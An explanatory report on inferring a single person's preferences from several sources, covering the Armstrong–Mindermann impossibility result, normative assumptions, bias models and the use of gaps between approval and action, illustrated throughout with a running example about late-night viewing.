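# Inferring one person's preferences from several sources: approval, choices and behaviour

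## What does it mean to infer one person's preferences from several sources?

Preference inference means working out what a person wants from what they do, what they choose when offered options, and what they call good or bad. Economists do this when they use till receipts to estimate what shoppers value. In artificial intelligence, it is called value learning or reward learning. It matters there because a machine that acts on someone's behalf needs some description of what that person wants, and few people could write one down. A learner that uses several kinds of evidence needs a way to interpret them when they conflict.

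Suppose that Ana is watching a series. Most nights an episode ends at about eleven, the next one starts by itself a few seconds later, and she watches it. When asked the following day, she says she approves of going to bed at eleven, and she also approves when she hears that a friend switched off at that hour. Nobody makes her watch, and she isn't lying about what she approves of. An assistant that ran her evenings would have to choose between starting the next episode and dimming the lights, and it would have grounds for either choice.

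### The terms

A preference is a ranking of outcomes by how much a person wants them. Ana prefers the window seat to the aisle if she would rather have it when nothing else is at stake. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*, part of a course on training AI systems with human judgments, philosophy, economics, optimal control and reinforcement learning each have their own idea of a preference, and the training method treats costs, rewards and preferences as interchangeable when they are not. Here, Ana's preference means what she would rather have happen, which may differ from what she chooses.

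A reward function represents preferences with numbers. It gives each outcome or course of behaviour a score, and a higher score stands for something the person wants more. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give the usual form for behaviour that unfolds over time. Each step earns a reward r, and the total is a sum in which later steps may count for less:

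total = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number usually between 0 and 1 that sets how much tomorrow counts relative to tonight. Suppose the next episode is worth 4 to Ana tonight, the tired morning after it is worth −6, and going to bed scores 0 on both days. If γ is 0.9, watching scores 4 − 5.4 = −1.4, which is worse than going to bed. If γ is 0.5, watching scores 4 − 3 = 1, which is better. The rewards are the same in both cases, and only γ differs. It is far from obvious whether a low γ is part of what Ana wants or a fault in how she chooses.

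A policy specifies what a person does in every situation. Kaufmann and colleagues write it as a function that gives every action a probability in every state. Part of Ana's policy might be to watch with probability 0.7 on a weeknight when the season is unfinished, and to go to bed when her sister is staying. Someone who observed her for long enough in enough different situations could in principle write out the whole policy.

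That would still not be a list of her preferences, because her behaviour also depends on her planner, the process that turns a reward function into behaviour, including any slips and shortcuts. For example, an office worker might like the bakery on the right far better than the canteen on the left, but turn left every day at noon out of habit. The habit is part of his planner, and his reward function still favours the bakery.

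The habit is a bias, a systematic departure from what would best satisfy the person's preferences. *Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) describes a bias as the way in which a person's "action selector", the planner that produces their actions, differs from a perfectly rational maximiser of the same preferences. A selector also produces the person's judgments, and this approval selector need not have the same faults. Ana's may be unaffected by the pull of an episode that has started playing.

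Armstrong's model also includes beliefs, which explain some behaviour that looks like bias. If Ana thinks the next episode lasts twenty minutes and it lasts fifty, she may have reasoned well from a false belief. Preferences in his model can also change. A wish for food that comes with hunger could count as a preference that hunger switches on, or as a standing preference for eating when hungry, and Armstrong sees no clear line between the two descriptions. If Ana wants different things at eleven at night and at noon, that difference can also be described either way.

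Revealed preferences are those an observer infers from what a person chooses or does. Stated preferences are those the observer infers from what the person says, including expressions of approval. Ana's revealed preference is for another episode and her stated preference is for bed. Either inference may be wrong, although the word "revealed" suggests that actions show what a person really wants and that statements do not.

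### The sources

A source is one kind of evidence about a person's preferences. The main ones differ in what they record:

| Source | What it records | In Ana's case |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | What a person does in the ordinary run of life | She lets the next episode play |
| Demonstrations | A course of behaviour that a person carries out and an observer treats as a sample of what they want | She goes through her evening routine so that an assistant can learn it |
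| Comparisons | Which of two options or courses of behaviour a person picks as better | Of two sketched evenings, she picks the one that ends at eleven |
| Approval | A judgment that an action or outcome is good or bad, whoever carried it out | She calls her friend's early night a good idea |
| Corrections | The change a person makes to what a machine or another person did | She moves the alarm an assistant set from 7:00 to 7:30 |
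| Words | What a person says about aims, reasons or changes they would like | She says she wants to be rested on Thursdays |
| Response times | How long a person takes to choose | She turns down a horror film at once and dithers between two comedies |

Most of these appear in Kaufmann and colleagues' catalogue of feedback, where approval is called critique. The catalogue also includes facial expressions and emergency stops, in which a person halts the machine, but not response times. Response times can be informative because a slower choice suggests that the two options are closer in value, although a long pause can also mean that the person was interrupted.

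Some sources in the table seem similar but differ in important ways. When people approve of something, they judge it on its own, so they have to apply the same private standard from one judgment to the next. A comparison is easier to give because the options are judged against each other, but Kaufmann and colleagues point out that each answer carries rather little information. A correction and an emergency stop both show that something was wrong, but an observer learns what the person wanted instead only from the correction. Kaufmann and colleagues therefore treat stops as a supplement that cannot support a reward function alone.

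Comparisons also don't fit neatly into either stated or revealed preferences. Ana makes a choice when she picks the evening that ends at eleven, but she is choosing from a brief description, at a time when no episode is playing.

Sources also differ in what the person intends. Kaufmann and colleagues distinguish literal feedback, a by-product of someone pursuing their own ends, from feedback that the person gives in order to teach. Ana is trying to tell someone something when she rates her friend's evening, but not when she is on the sofa. That is some reason to expect the two sources to have different errors, though how different they are has to be measured. Demonstrations show how much intent can matter. Kaufmann and colleagues note that people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine. A driver who tailgates, for example, may well want a self-driving car to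 keep its distance.

### Accuracy and bias

Why use more than one source at all? There are two quite different reasons, and they are easy to run together. A crude sum helps to keep them apart:

reading = preference + bias + noise

Noise is whatever varies from one occasion to the next for no lasting reason, such as a dull episode, a headache or a slip of the thumb on the remote. More data averages it out. Suppose Ana watches on 70 per cent of nights in the long run, and each night is independent of the others. A week of observation then gives an estimate of her rate with a standard error of about 17 percentage points, and a year reduces that to a little over 2. The first aim of using several sources is accuracy, which a second source can improve in the same way, as if it added more nights to the record.

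Much of the practical work on combining feedback has this kind of aim. Kaufmann and colleagues describe a common recipe that first estimates the reward function from people's demonstrations, which may be very poor, and then refines the estimate using judgments on well-chosen examples. Demonstrations carry more information per item, but judgments are easier to give, so the two complement each other.

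The second aim of combining sources is to separate preference from bias, and it depends on the sources having different biases. Collecting more data from one source doesn't remove its bias. After a year, an observer knows almost exactly how often Ana watches another episode but is no closer to knowing whether she wants to. Similarly, a bathroom scale that reads two kilos heavy will still do so at the hundredth weighing. A second scale with the same fault will give the same wrong weight, which does harm if it makes the owner more confident. If the second scale has a different fault, it will give a different weight, and the owner will learn that at least one scale is wrong, though not yet which.

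Someone who wants an accurate estimate treats a gap between sources as a nuisance and pools the data until it disappears. Pooling Ana's actions with her approvals gives a mild preference for both going to bed and watching television, which matches neither what she does nor what she approves of. Someone who wants to find the bias has to do the opposite and keep the two records apart, because the gap between them is the evidence of bias. With more data, a method can therefore predict Ana's next actions very well and still reveal nothing about her bias.

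### The exchange of 2020

The idea of using the gap in this way comes from a discussion on LessWrong, a forum whose members often write about AI, and its sister site, the AI Alignment Forum. On 18 August 2020 Stuart Armstrong, an AI alignment researcher, published the post that contains the definition of bias above. He wanted to spell out the practical consequences of an impossibility result: no amount of observed behaviour can by itself separate a person's preferences from their beliefs and biases. Any method for separating them must rest on normative assumptions, which are claims about a person's preferences, beliefs or biases that observation alone cannot establish. One of Armstrong's examples is "People are at least weakly rational".

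Samuel Dylan Martin, whose handle is SDM, answered in the comments. His LessWrong profile lists a master's degree in AI from Edinburgh and work in AI governance. Martin proposed using a person's approval as a second source of evidence alongside their actions, with its own biases. He granted that if the two sources always agreed, the second would improve accuracy but not remove bias. Armstrong replied briefly that there were useful insights to mull over. Martin then wrote that several sources "might be a useful way to reduce the number of (potentially mistaken) normative assumptions".

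He seems to have meant "reduce" modestly. He expected that people would still have to label some things as biases by hand, and he called the size of the reduction an empirical question. The comment thread offers little support for his claim, since it contains no theorem or experiment, but the claim is definite enough to check.

### One person, not many

Martin's line was about a model of a single human. He named the aggregation of many people's preferences as a second area where value learning seems to need strong normative assumptions, and he had ideas about that too, involving voting. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) also separates the two cases. It lists one thesis that an AI system should satisfy the preferences of the one person it serves, and another that a system serving several people should satisfy their preferences in aggregate.

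Inferring one person's preferences from several sources is a different kind of problem from combining the preferences of several people. Suppose Ana's brother Ben moves in and wants the television on until one in the morning, while Ana now wants the house quiet. Both know exactly what they want, and neither is biased. More evidence about either of them won't resolve the conflict, because that requires a rule for how much each person's wishes should count. When Ana's own actions and approvals conflict, only one person's wishes are involved. If one set of preferences lies behind both, the conflict must come from bias, belief or noise, and evidence can help show which.

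Even a machine built to serve only one person has to distinguish that person's preferences from their biases. Martin makes this point in a note on LessWrong, observing that many research programmes would be content with a machine that served a single user reliably.

The distinction matters in practice because data sets often mix people. Kaufmann and colleagues allow that the "human" who answers a system's questions may be a group. Using a group may be harmless for some purposes, but it ruins the comparison between actions and approvals that matters for bias. If the actions are Ana's and the approvals come from a thousand strangers, a gap between them may show only that Ana differs from other people. Both have to come from Ana, close enough together in time that she hasn't changed her mind.

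Even then, Martin assumes "by specification" that a person has the same preferences when acting as when approving, so any difference between their actions and their approval must come from something else. Ana might want different things on the sofa than at breakfast, so this is an assumption about her preferences, though a natural one to make about a single person.

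## Why can observed behaviour alone not settle what a person prefers?

No amount of watching Ana can establish her preferences without some assumptions about them. Arbital's *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* breaks the attractive idea of learning preferences from observation into three steps: observe what the user says and does, infer what the user prefers, and try to make the world better by that standard. Engineers can start building such systems now, but observation alone cannot complete the second step.

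Armstrong and Mindermann proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) that observed behaviour alone cannot settle what a person prefers. They presented the paper in 2018 at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference formerly named NIPS. Armstrong wrote his 2020 post to explain this impossibility result. The central proof takes one line, and most of the paper deals with the obvious reply that we should pick the simplest explanation of the behaviour.

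### Planners and reward functions

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person's world by its states, the actions available, and the chance that each action leads to each next state. A reward function R gives every combination of state and action a number between −1 and 1. A policy π names one action for every state, and the planner p takes a reward function and returns a policy. A person is then a pair (p, R), and a pair fits the person's behaviour when

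p(R) = π

A state can include the whole history up to that point, so notation that assigns one action to each state can still describe someone who watches on some nights and not on others.

To make the observer's job as easy as possible, they then assume that the observer already knows the person's whole policy π, including what the person would do in situations that have never come up. There is no noise left to average out, so another month on Ana's sofa would add nothing. The only remaining task is to split π back into p and R.

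For every policy π and every reward function R, some planner maps R to π (Theorem 1). To prove this, let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. Then p(R) = π for every R, so even complete knowledge of the policy rules out no reward function.

Researchers already knew of milder ambiguities. Adding a constant to every reward changes no choice, and this is harmless because the person's ranking of outcomes stays the same. Other gaps close once the observer has seen a perfectly rational person act in enough different environments. An unknown planner is worse on both counts, since it can reverse the ranking and no new environment need help. (Some ambiguity remains even when the planner is known, but that is a separate problem.)

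### Four accounts of Ana's evenings

Suppose, to keep things simple, that Ana always lets the next episode play unless her sister is staying, in which case she goes to bed. Each of these four pairs produces exactly that policy:

| Account | Planner | Ordinary night: watch / bed | Sister staying: watch / bed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | Picks the action with the highest reward | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 |
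| Anti-rational | Picks the action with the lowest reward | −1 / 0 | 0 / −1 |
| Indifferent | Returns Ana's policy whatever the rewards are | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Present-biased | Counts tomorrow's rewards at half their value | 4 tonight and −6 tomorrow / 0 | 1 tonight and −6 tomorrow / 0 |

The present-biased account reuses the earlier figures for an ordinary night: with tomorrow at half value, watching scores 1 and Ana watches, although at full value it scores −2. When her sister is there, watching is less fun, and even the discounted sum is 1 − 3 = −2. (Dividing these figures by 6 would bring them into the paper's range without changing any choice.)

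Armstrong and Mindermann call the rational, anti-rational and indifferent accounts degenerate pairs. Anyone can build them mechanically from a policy. The rational pair assigns a reward of 1 to whatever the person does in each state and 0 to everything else, and its planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward. Reversing the signs of both the reward and the planner produces the anti-rational pair. The indifferent pair uses the planner from the proof of Theorem 1.

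A cleverer test cannot rule out the degenerate pairs, because whoever builds them copies them from the record of behaviour. Suppose Ana sets a timer at eight o'clock that will switch the television off at eleven. She seems to be guarding against temptation, but each degenerate pair can be extended to fit. In the rational account, setting the timer also earns 1, because she likes setting timers. In the anti-rational account, she hates both timers and television. The indifferent planner gets one more line, for setting the timer. Observation does eliminate some other pairs. For example, the present-biased pair with these figures would fail if Ana carried on watching while her sister was staying.

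Probability theory gives the same answer. When evidence arrives, the odds between two accounts change by this factor:

P(behaviour | one account) / P(behaviour | the other account)

If both accounts always predict the same behaviour, the factor is 1 and the odds do not change. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a forum post about the paper, compares this with a theory that invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. No data could separate that theory from Einstein's. The choice between them hardly matters in practice, since a physicist would get the same predictions from either, but the choice between accounts of a person's preferences matters a great deal because a machine may act on them. On an ordinary night, an assistant maximising Ana's rewards would start the next episode under the rational account, keep the television off under the anti-rational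 one, and dim the lights under the present-biased one. A commenter on the post gives a more troubling example, in which one machine might infer that a man drinks coffee by mistake and would rather stop, while another might infer that he wants heroin and is making a mistake by not taking any.

An assistant would not avoid the problem by copying Ana's behaviour without asking what she prefers, because it would also copy any bias she has and would start the next episode. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) does list imitation as effective where data are plentiful and new situations resemble old ones, as in highway driving.

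### How costly a wrong guess can be

A machine that cannot identify R might still hope to hedge. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the damage by regret, the best total reward anyone could have obtained minus the total that the machine's policy obtains:

Reg(π, R) = V*(R) − V^π(R)

Here π is the machine's own policy, V^π(R) is the total reward it earns under R, and V*(R) is the highest total achievable under R. A bound that Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 for machines with corrupted reward signals applies here too. Whatever policy the machine follows, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half of the largest regret possible in that environment.

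The example of Ana's assistant shows where the half comes from. Suppose the assistant acts once, either starting the episode or dimming the lights, and Ana may value each option anywhere from −1 to 1. If it always starts the episode, its regret could be 2, the maximum, because Ana might value the episode at −1 and dim lights at 1. If it tosses a coin, its expected regret in the same case is 1, and no other rule has a better worst case. The paper's introduction calls the potential regret "near-maximal", which is a stronger claim than the inequality supports. Half of the maximum is still a poor guarantee for an assistant with complete knowledge of Ana's behaviour.

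### Why simplicity does not help

A planner that ignores its input seems like a cheat. We might rule it out by choosing the simplest pair of planner and preferences that fits the behaviour, just as physicists would reject a theory that adds unnecessary entities such as angels.

Armstrong and Mindermann make the proposal exact by measuring a pair's complexity as its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. A simplicity prior then gives shorter programs more weight, typically halving the weight for each extra bit. Applying p to R recovers π from any fitting pair, and this takes only one short instruction, so no fitting pair can be much simpler than π. Degenerate pairs are among the simplest fitting pairs because they need little beyond π itself. The indifferent pair, for example, needs only the program for π and a line that discards the input.

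Suppose, for illustration, that it takes 10,000 bits to describe Ana's policy, 10,050 to describe the indifferent pair, and 10,500 to describe a sensible account of her tastes and her present bias. Under a simplicity prior, the indifferent pair would then be 2^450 times as probable as the sensible account.

Reversing the signs causes a different problem. Define −p as the planner that does with R what p would do with −R. Then

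−p(−R) = p(R) = π

Even an observer who has found the right account of Ana's preferences and her planner can negate both. The new account describes a woman who wants to be exhausted and whose planner is bad at achieving that. It fits her behaviour every night just as well as the right account does, and its program is at most about two minus signs longer.

Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't make the idea work. A penalty on slow programs would count against the rational pair, which has to run Ana's policy once for every available action to find the best one, but Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that a small wrapper removes the delay if the planner may read the reward function's code. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex, as others suggested, would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but someone could still use the indifferent pair in half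 of the states and the rational pair in the other half, and divide the complexity however they liked.

Theorem 1 and the fit of the three degenerate pairs are proved outright, but the claims about simplicity depend on the programming language. In a language designed so that the code for the sensible pair is "0" and every rival takes pages, the sensible pair is the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore require a "c-reasonable" language, in which a few basic operations, such as applying a planner or flipping both signs, add at most c bits. For such a language, they prove that the degenerate pairs lie within c bits of the simplest fitting pair, and that every pair lies within c bits of its negative. Deciding which languages are reasonable is a long-standing open problem.

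The size of c matters more than the word "comparable" suggests, because 20 bits change the prior by a factor of about a million. A reviewer for NIPS (2018) complained about a constant of this kind in the submitted draft and asked for an upper bound. The same reviewer thought that the regret result added little to Everitt's and that the simplicity argument was the real contribution.

Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture (Conjecture 9 in their paper) that the sensible pair is much more complex than the simplest ones. The conjecture could be false, because the shortest way to generate Ana's behaviour may be to write down what she likes and how she discounts, and run the result. They give several reasons to doubt this. A sensible pair has to specify how strong each bias is in every situation, including why anchoring, the pull of an irrelevant number on the price someone will pay, seems stronger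 for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what is rational. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky questioned people about a well-known puzzle over gambles in 1974, their subjects gave different answers, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Thousands of years of work on human rationality have also produced no simple recipe for it.

The disagreement seems the best of these reasons. The policy already includes how much a number shifts Ana's price for chocolate, and a sensible pair adds the judgement that this shift is a bias. If such judgements vary with culture and mood, they contain information that the policy lacks. Even if the conjecture is false, a simplicity prior could favour the sensible pair over the degenerate ones by at most c bits, and it would still give no principled way to tell that pair from its negative.

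### Normative assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann link their result to David Hume's claim that no one can derive what ought to be from what is without some further premise. They also put it in terms of probability:

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p), summed over all planners p

To judge how likely Ana's behaviour would be if she preferred sleep, an observer has to judge how likely each planner is. An observer who gives no weight to present bias will conclude from her watching that she wants to watch, while one who expects present bias may conclude that she prefers sleep. Observing her policy cannot show either of them to be wrong.

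The further premise is a normative assumption. *Normative assumptions*, another forum post, defines these as assumptions that distinguish between pairs generating the same policy. In Ana's case, the assumption that "people are at least weakly rational" rules out the anti-rational and indifferent accounts. It leaves the rational and present-biased accounts, which differ on whether to dim the lights.

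Assuming that stated regret is accurate might help separate those two accounts. Suppose Ana says at breakfast that she shouldn't have watched. Under this assumption, her remark is evidence against her having wanted to watch. Otherwise, it is just more behaviour, which the rational account can explain by supposing that she enjoys complaining.

Many such assumptions are about what should be irrelevant to a choice. No one finds it irrational to want cereal in the morning and curry at lunch, because appetite changes over the day. People call it irrational when the price someone would pay for a bottle of wine depends on a random number. A commenter on *Normative assumptions* points out that even a money pump, a series of trades that leaves someone with the same goods but less money, does not by itself prove irrationality, because the victim might enjoy trading. An observer needs some view of what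 sort of thing people care about to call the trades a mistake. Judging Ana's case requires a similar view about an episode that starts by itself.

People constantly judge what others prefer, and they often agree. Because the theorem also applies to human observers, Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this agreement that people share assumptions they did not learn from observation.

Even looking inside a person's head would not settle what they prefer without a further assumption. An appendix to the paper describes a poker player, Alice, who calls a bet with a strong hand. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter her opponent, Bob, and have judged from his confidence that he will win. These two reward functions are exact opposites, but either could lead her to call. If Alice ran a program with a variable accurately labelled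 as her chance of winning, reading the program would show which one she has. Brains don't have labelled variables, so an observer would have to assume which brain activity represents what.

### Modelling the bias, or learning it

One response is to write the bias into the model. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, inferred preferences, false beliefs and present bias together from short walks around a grid of restaurants. Their simulated people discount a reward that is d steps away by the factor

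1 / (1 + kd)

where k sets the strength of the bias. With k = 1 and d in days, $100 now beats $110 tomorrow, because the second counts as only $55. Put both off by 30 days and the order reverses, at about $3.23 against $3.44. A "naive" agent doesn't see such reversals coming, while a "sophisticated" one plans around them.

In one example from Evans and colleagues, a walker takes the shortest route towards a vegetarian cafe but goes into a doughnut shop on the way. Someone who had wanted doughnuts all along would have gone to an identical shop nearer the start, and someone who simply preferred the cafe would have reached it. The route makes sense if she prefers the cafe, but not by enough to resist doughnuts up close. They also ran their model, which allows for this bias, on three walks, two ending at the doughnut shop and one at the cafe. It gave a probability of 0.59 that the walker preferred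 the cafe, whereas a model without the bias inferred that she preferred doughnuts.

An assistant would need to reach this kind of conclusion about Ana. It is inferred from actions alone, but it depends on assumptions built into the model. The model's noise setting runs from random choice to perfect maximisation, which leaves out anti-rational agents, and its set of possible biases is fixed in advance. The check on its answers also relied on human judgment. Of 50 people who saw the same three walks, 54 per cent thought that the walker preferred the cafe, with a margin of 7 points either way, which does not exclude an even split. Evans and colleagues listed finding a standard other than human inferences as a priority. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* extends the modelling of particular biases to those that involve attention.

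Assuming the wrong bias can lead an observer to infer the wrong preference from behaviour. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline because they underestimated the work. A model that allows only for present bias might conclude that the student enjoys writing through the night. A machine trying to help could then delete the draft so that the student can do it again.

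Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data instead, using a neural network that takes a world and a reward function and returns a policy. They first had to assume that a person plans the same way across similar tasks, which gives the network many examples of one planner. This doesn't rule out the reversed pair, because someone who minimises −R in every task behaves just like someone who maximises R. So they added one of two further assumptions, either that the person is close to optimal or that the observer already knows what the person wants in some of the tasks. In the second case, they trained the network on the tasks with known rewards, then held the learned planner fixed while inferring the rewards in the rest.

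The researchers tested this on simulated agents with known biases in a simple navigation task. Learning the planner could lead to better inferences than assuming the wrong one. But replacing an exact planner with a neural network lost far more accuracy than learning the planner gained, even when the researchers supplied some of the rewards. Better networks might reduce that loss, but someone would still have to say what Ana wants on at least a few evenings, or vouch for her being nearly rational.

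A person may also choose badly because they are still finding out what they like, as when someone tries several film genres before settling on thrillers. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) examines what an observer can infer from such a person. If the person is a "no-regret" learner, meaning that their average shortfall from the best choice shrinks to zero over time, the observer can learn which action is best but generally nothing more. If someone always picks thrillers, they may enjoy only thrillers, or they may like every genre equally.

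Abdel Sadek and colleagues get further by assuming that the person's choices become Boltzmann-rational, which means that the person picks better options more often, but not always. The rate of each choice then shows how much better one option is than another. If Ana watches on 70 per cent of nights, the difference between watching and going to bed is

R(watch) − R(bed) = ln(0.7 / 0.3) / β ≈ 0.85 / β

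where β is the rationality coefficient, the number that says how reliably she picks the better option. If β is 1, watching is better by 0.85, and if β is 2, by about 0.42. A β of −1 would make bed better by 0.85, with no change in the record. Abdel Sadek and colleagues require β to be zero or more, which excludes the anti-rational account by assumption. They also suppose that the learner's estimate of the rewards converges to the truth. That is plausible for someone choosing between film genres, but less so for Ana if the pull of the next episode is as strong in its hundredth week as in its first.

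### How many assumptions would be enough?

All of these methods need normative assumptions, so the practical question is how many. In the more optimistic of two scenarios in Armstrong's 2020 post, a few labelled examples are enough. Someone tells the algorithm that anchoring, as shown in a given experiment, is a bias, and that people often fail to think of courses of action they have never seen. These labels contain little information, but they may let the algorithm make sense of psychology papers, encyclopaedias and novels, in which people often explain what they and others want.

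Without the labels, all of that writing is only more behaviour. An algorithm could predict every word of a psychology paper and still treat it only as something its author did, much as a voter can listen to a dishonest politician without believing him. Armstrong sees this as circular, because the algorithm needs to know roughly what a preference is before it can learn from the literature on preferences.

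In the pessimistic scenario, the labels don't generalise because biases and preferences are too entangled. Anchoring is one example. *Normative assumptions* describes three reasons why a buyer might offer more or less for the same product: the buyer has just heard a random number, the seller has insulted or complimented them in private, or the seller has done so while the exchange is being broadcast. The post treats the response to the random number as a bias, the response to the broadcast remark as perfectly rational, and the response to the private remark as somewhere in between. *Three anchorings* presents a similar series, with chocolates whose prices differ because of a single detail, and ends with a plain difference in taste. Yet anchoring has little in common with hindsight bias or racial bias. If some biases are closer to tastes than to other biases, an algorithm that has seen a few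 labelled cases may draw the boundary in the wrong place.

Armstrong expects such an algorithm to do well near its examples and to make large errors further away. Correcting it would help only until it reached the next unlabelled area. Greater intelligence would not solve the problem either, just as a better image classifier would not recover the right categories from wrongly labelled pictures. He doesn't say which scenario is true, and the post contains no experiment that would settle it.

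## What can the gap between approval and action reveal?

If Ana watches another episode and then disapproves of having watched it, the mismatch may help show where she is biased. Martin suggested this in reply to Armstrong's 2020 post, hoping that a learner might then need fewer labelled examples of bias. A learner that uses this gap still needs normative assumptions, but a vague assumption can be enough where it would otherwise need a precise one.

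### Martin's argument

Martin assumes that a person has the same preferences and beliefs when acting as when approving. So when the episode ends at eleven, Ana still wants to be rested and still knows when her alarm will ring. From those preferences and beliefs, her action selector selects another episode, while at breakfast her approval selector favours having gone to bed. Since the inputs are the same and the outputs conflict, the selectors must differ. Two perfectly rational selectors would have agreed, so at least one is biased.

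That much follows from the premises. Martin also hopes to attribute whatever stays the same across the two sources to preferences and beliefs. This step is weaker because the same bias may affect both. Hearing a large random number, for example, may raise both the price a shopper offers for a bottle of wine and the price she would call sensible. Her actions and approvals would then agree partly because of anchoring.

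He puts the idea in terms of principal component analysis, which summarises a large dataset by the few patterns that account for most of its variation. Armstrong expected every such pattern in a person's behaviour to mix preferences, beliefs and biases. Martin expected the patterns in the person's approvals to mix them too, but with different biases, so a learner could compare the two.

The premise about beliefs is easy to violate by accident. If Ana learns how long an episode was only after watching it, her disapproval at breakfast reflects better information, and her action selector may have worked perfectly. An observer can reduce this problem by telling her the length and asking for her verdict before she watches. It is harder to ensure that the premise about preferences holds, since Ana may really care less about rest at night than in the morning.

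Martin left some labelling to people and the size of the saving to be determined by experiment. He also required that the two sources differ in ways that come from bias, which he thought happens "at least some of the time".

### The impossibility result with two sources

Armstrong and Mindermann proved their theorem for a single policy, and Martin did not work out how adding approvals affects it. The derivation here and the calculations about Ana that follow are this report's own, but the first step is a small extension of Armstrong and Mindermann's proof.

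Let π be everything Ana would do and α everything she would approve or disapprove of, in every possible situation. An account of Ana now needs a reward function R, an action selector p and an approval selector q. It fits if

p(R) = π and q(R) = α

If p always returns π and q always returns α, regardless of input, both equations hold for any reward function. Even complete knowledge of Ana's actions and approvals therefore rules out no reward function. Reversing the signs of p, q and R also works, since −p(−R) = π and −q(−R) = α. Adding more sources would not help, because each would have its own unknown selector.

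Telling someone that you approve is also behaviour, so a learner needs an assumption about how approvals arise to treat it as anything more. Martin calls approval "technically external to observing the human's behaviour", but the external part must be that assumption.

Suppose an observer has already narrowed down R by making assumptions about Ana's actions, but assumes nothing about the approval selector q. Some q returns Ana's approvals regardless of the reward function, so her approvals can't rule out any of the remaining candidates. To learn more about R from her approvals, the observer has to restrict q.

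An observer could assume that Ana approves of exactly what she prefers. The observer can then infer her preferences from her approvals alone, and use her actions only to measure the bias in her behaviour. To learn about her preferences from the gap between approval and action, the observer has to link the two selectors, for example by assuming that Ana weighs tonight's viewing against tomorrow's rest both when she approves and when she acts, and that only the weight she gives tomorrow differs.

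### Ana's two switch points

A small model shows how far such a link goes. Let x be the viewing time that an episode offers Ana now, and y the rest that it costs her later, both in minutes. Let k be the value to her of a minute of rest compared with a minute of viewing. Watching is worth it when x is greater than ky. Each selector, however, multiplies the later benefit by its own weight, b_act when she acts and b_app when she approves:

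Ana watches when x/y > k × b_act

Ana approves of watching when x/y > k × b_app

A weight of 1 is unbiased. A lower weight neglects tomorrow, and a higher one exaggerates it.

Suppose the observer finds that Ana starts watching once x/y passes 0.6 but approves of watching only once it passes 0.9. She will then watch a 45-minute episode if it costs her less than 75 minutes of rest, but she approves only if it costs less than 50. Dividing one switch point by the other gives

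b_act / b_app = 0.6 / 0.9 = 2/3

so Ana gives tomorrow two-thirds as much weight when she acts as when she approves. More observations would make this ratio more precise, but they would never determine k. Doubling k and halving both weights leaves both switch points where they were.

Here are four of the infinitely many combinations that fit, along with what each implies for a night on which a 45-minute episode costs an hour of rest:

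| Interpretation | k | b_act | b_app | Value of the lost hour, in minutes of viewing | Better for Ana |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval is unbiased | 0.9 | 0.67 | 1 | 54 | Bed |
| Action is unbiased | 0.6 | 1 | 1.5 | 36 | Watching |
| The errors are equal and opposite | 0.75 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 45 | Neither |
| Both neglect tomorrow | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 72 | Bed |

On this night Ana watches the episode and disapproves of watching it. If her approvals are unbiased, an assistant should dim the lights. If her actions are unbiased, it should start the episode and take her disapproval as a sign that she worries too much about the morning. The gap shows that the weights differ, but it doesn't show which one is wrong.

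An assistant also can't simply trust Ana on the nights when her actions and approvals agree. Suppose she loses only 45 minutes of rest by watching the episode. She watches and approves, but if both selectors neglect tomorrow as in the last row, the lost rest is worth 54 minutes of viewing and she would have been better off going to bed.

The switch points could also be explained without any bias, if both weights are 1 and k is 0.6 late at night and 0.9 in the morning. Martin's assumption that preferences stay the same rules out this explanation.

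### Counting the assumptions

With actions alone, the observer has one equation, k × b_act = 0.6, and two unknowns. Approvals add a second equation, k × b_app = 0.9, but also a third unknown, b_app, so the observer is still one equation short. The observer must also make two more assumptions, that Ana's approvals come from weighing x against y and that k is the same for approvals and actions.

Using Ana's approvals as well as her actions lets the observer make a much vaguer final assumption, without putting a figure on her bias. Suppose the observer assumes only that Ana never gives later benefits more than their full weight. Her actions alone then imply that k is at least 0.6, which leaves open what she should do when the episode would take an hour from her rest. Adding her approvals raises the lower bound to 0.9, so going to bed is clearly better.

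A different vague assumption is Martin's view that approval is typically "less (or at least differently) biased" than action. If Ana's approvals are only differently biased, the observer learns the ratio of the weights but nothing about k. If they are less biased, meaning that b_app is closer to 1 than b_act is, then k must be above 0.75, the value at which the two errors are equal. This is again enough to favour bed on the night in question.

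| | Actions only | Actions and approvals |
|---|---|---|
| How selectors work | Assumed for actions | Assumed for actions and for approvals |
| Same preferences behind both sources | Not needed | Assumed |
| To find k exactly | A figure for b_act | A figure for either b_act or b_app |
| If no weight exceeds 1 | k is at least 0.6 | k is at least 0.9 |
| If approval is the less biased source | No use | k is above 0.75 |

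If we assume b_app = 1, the estimate of b_act may also be useful for other activities. Suppose Ana has never told anyone what she thinks about playing computer games at night, but she plays whenever x/y passes 0.4. If her actions give tomorrow two-thirds of its proper weight for games too, then k for games is 0.6. The assumption about approval has then helped us estimate k for an activity without any approval data. This is roughly the reduction in labels that Martin hoped for, although it depends on the bias being the same for both activities.

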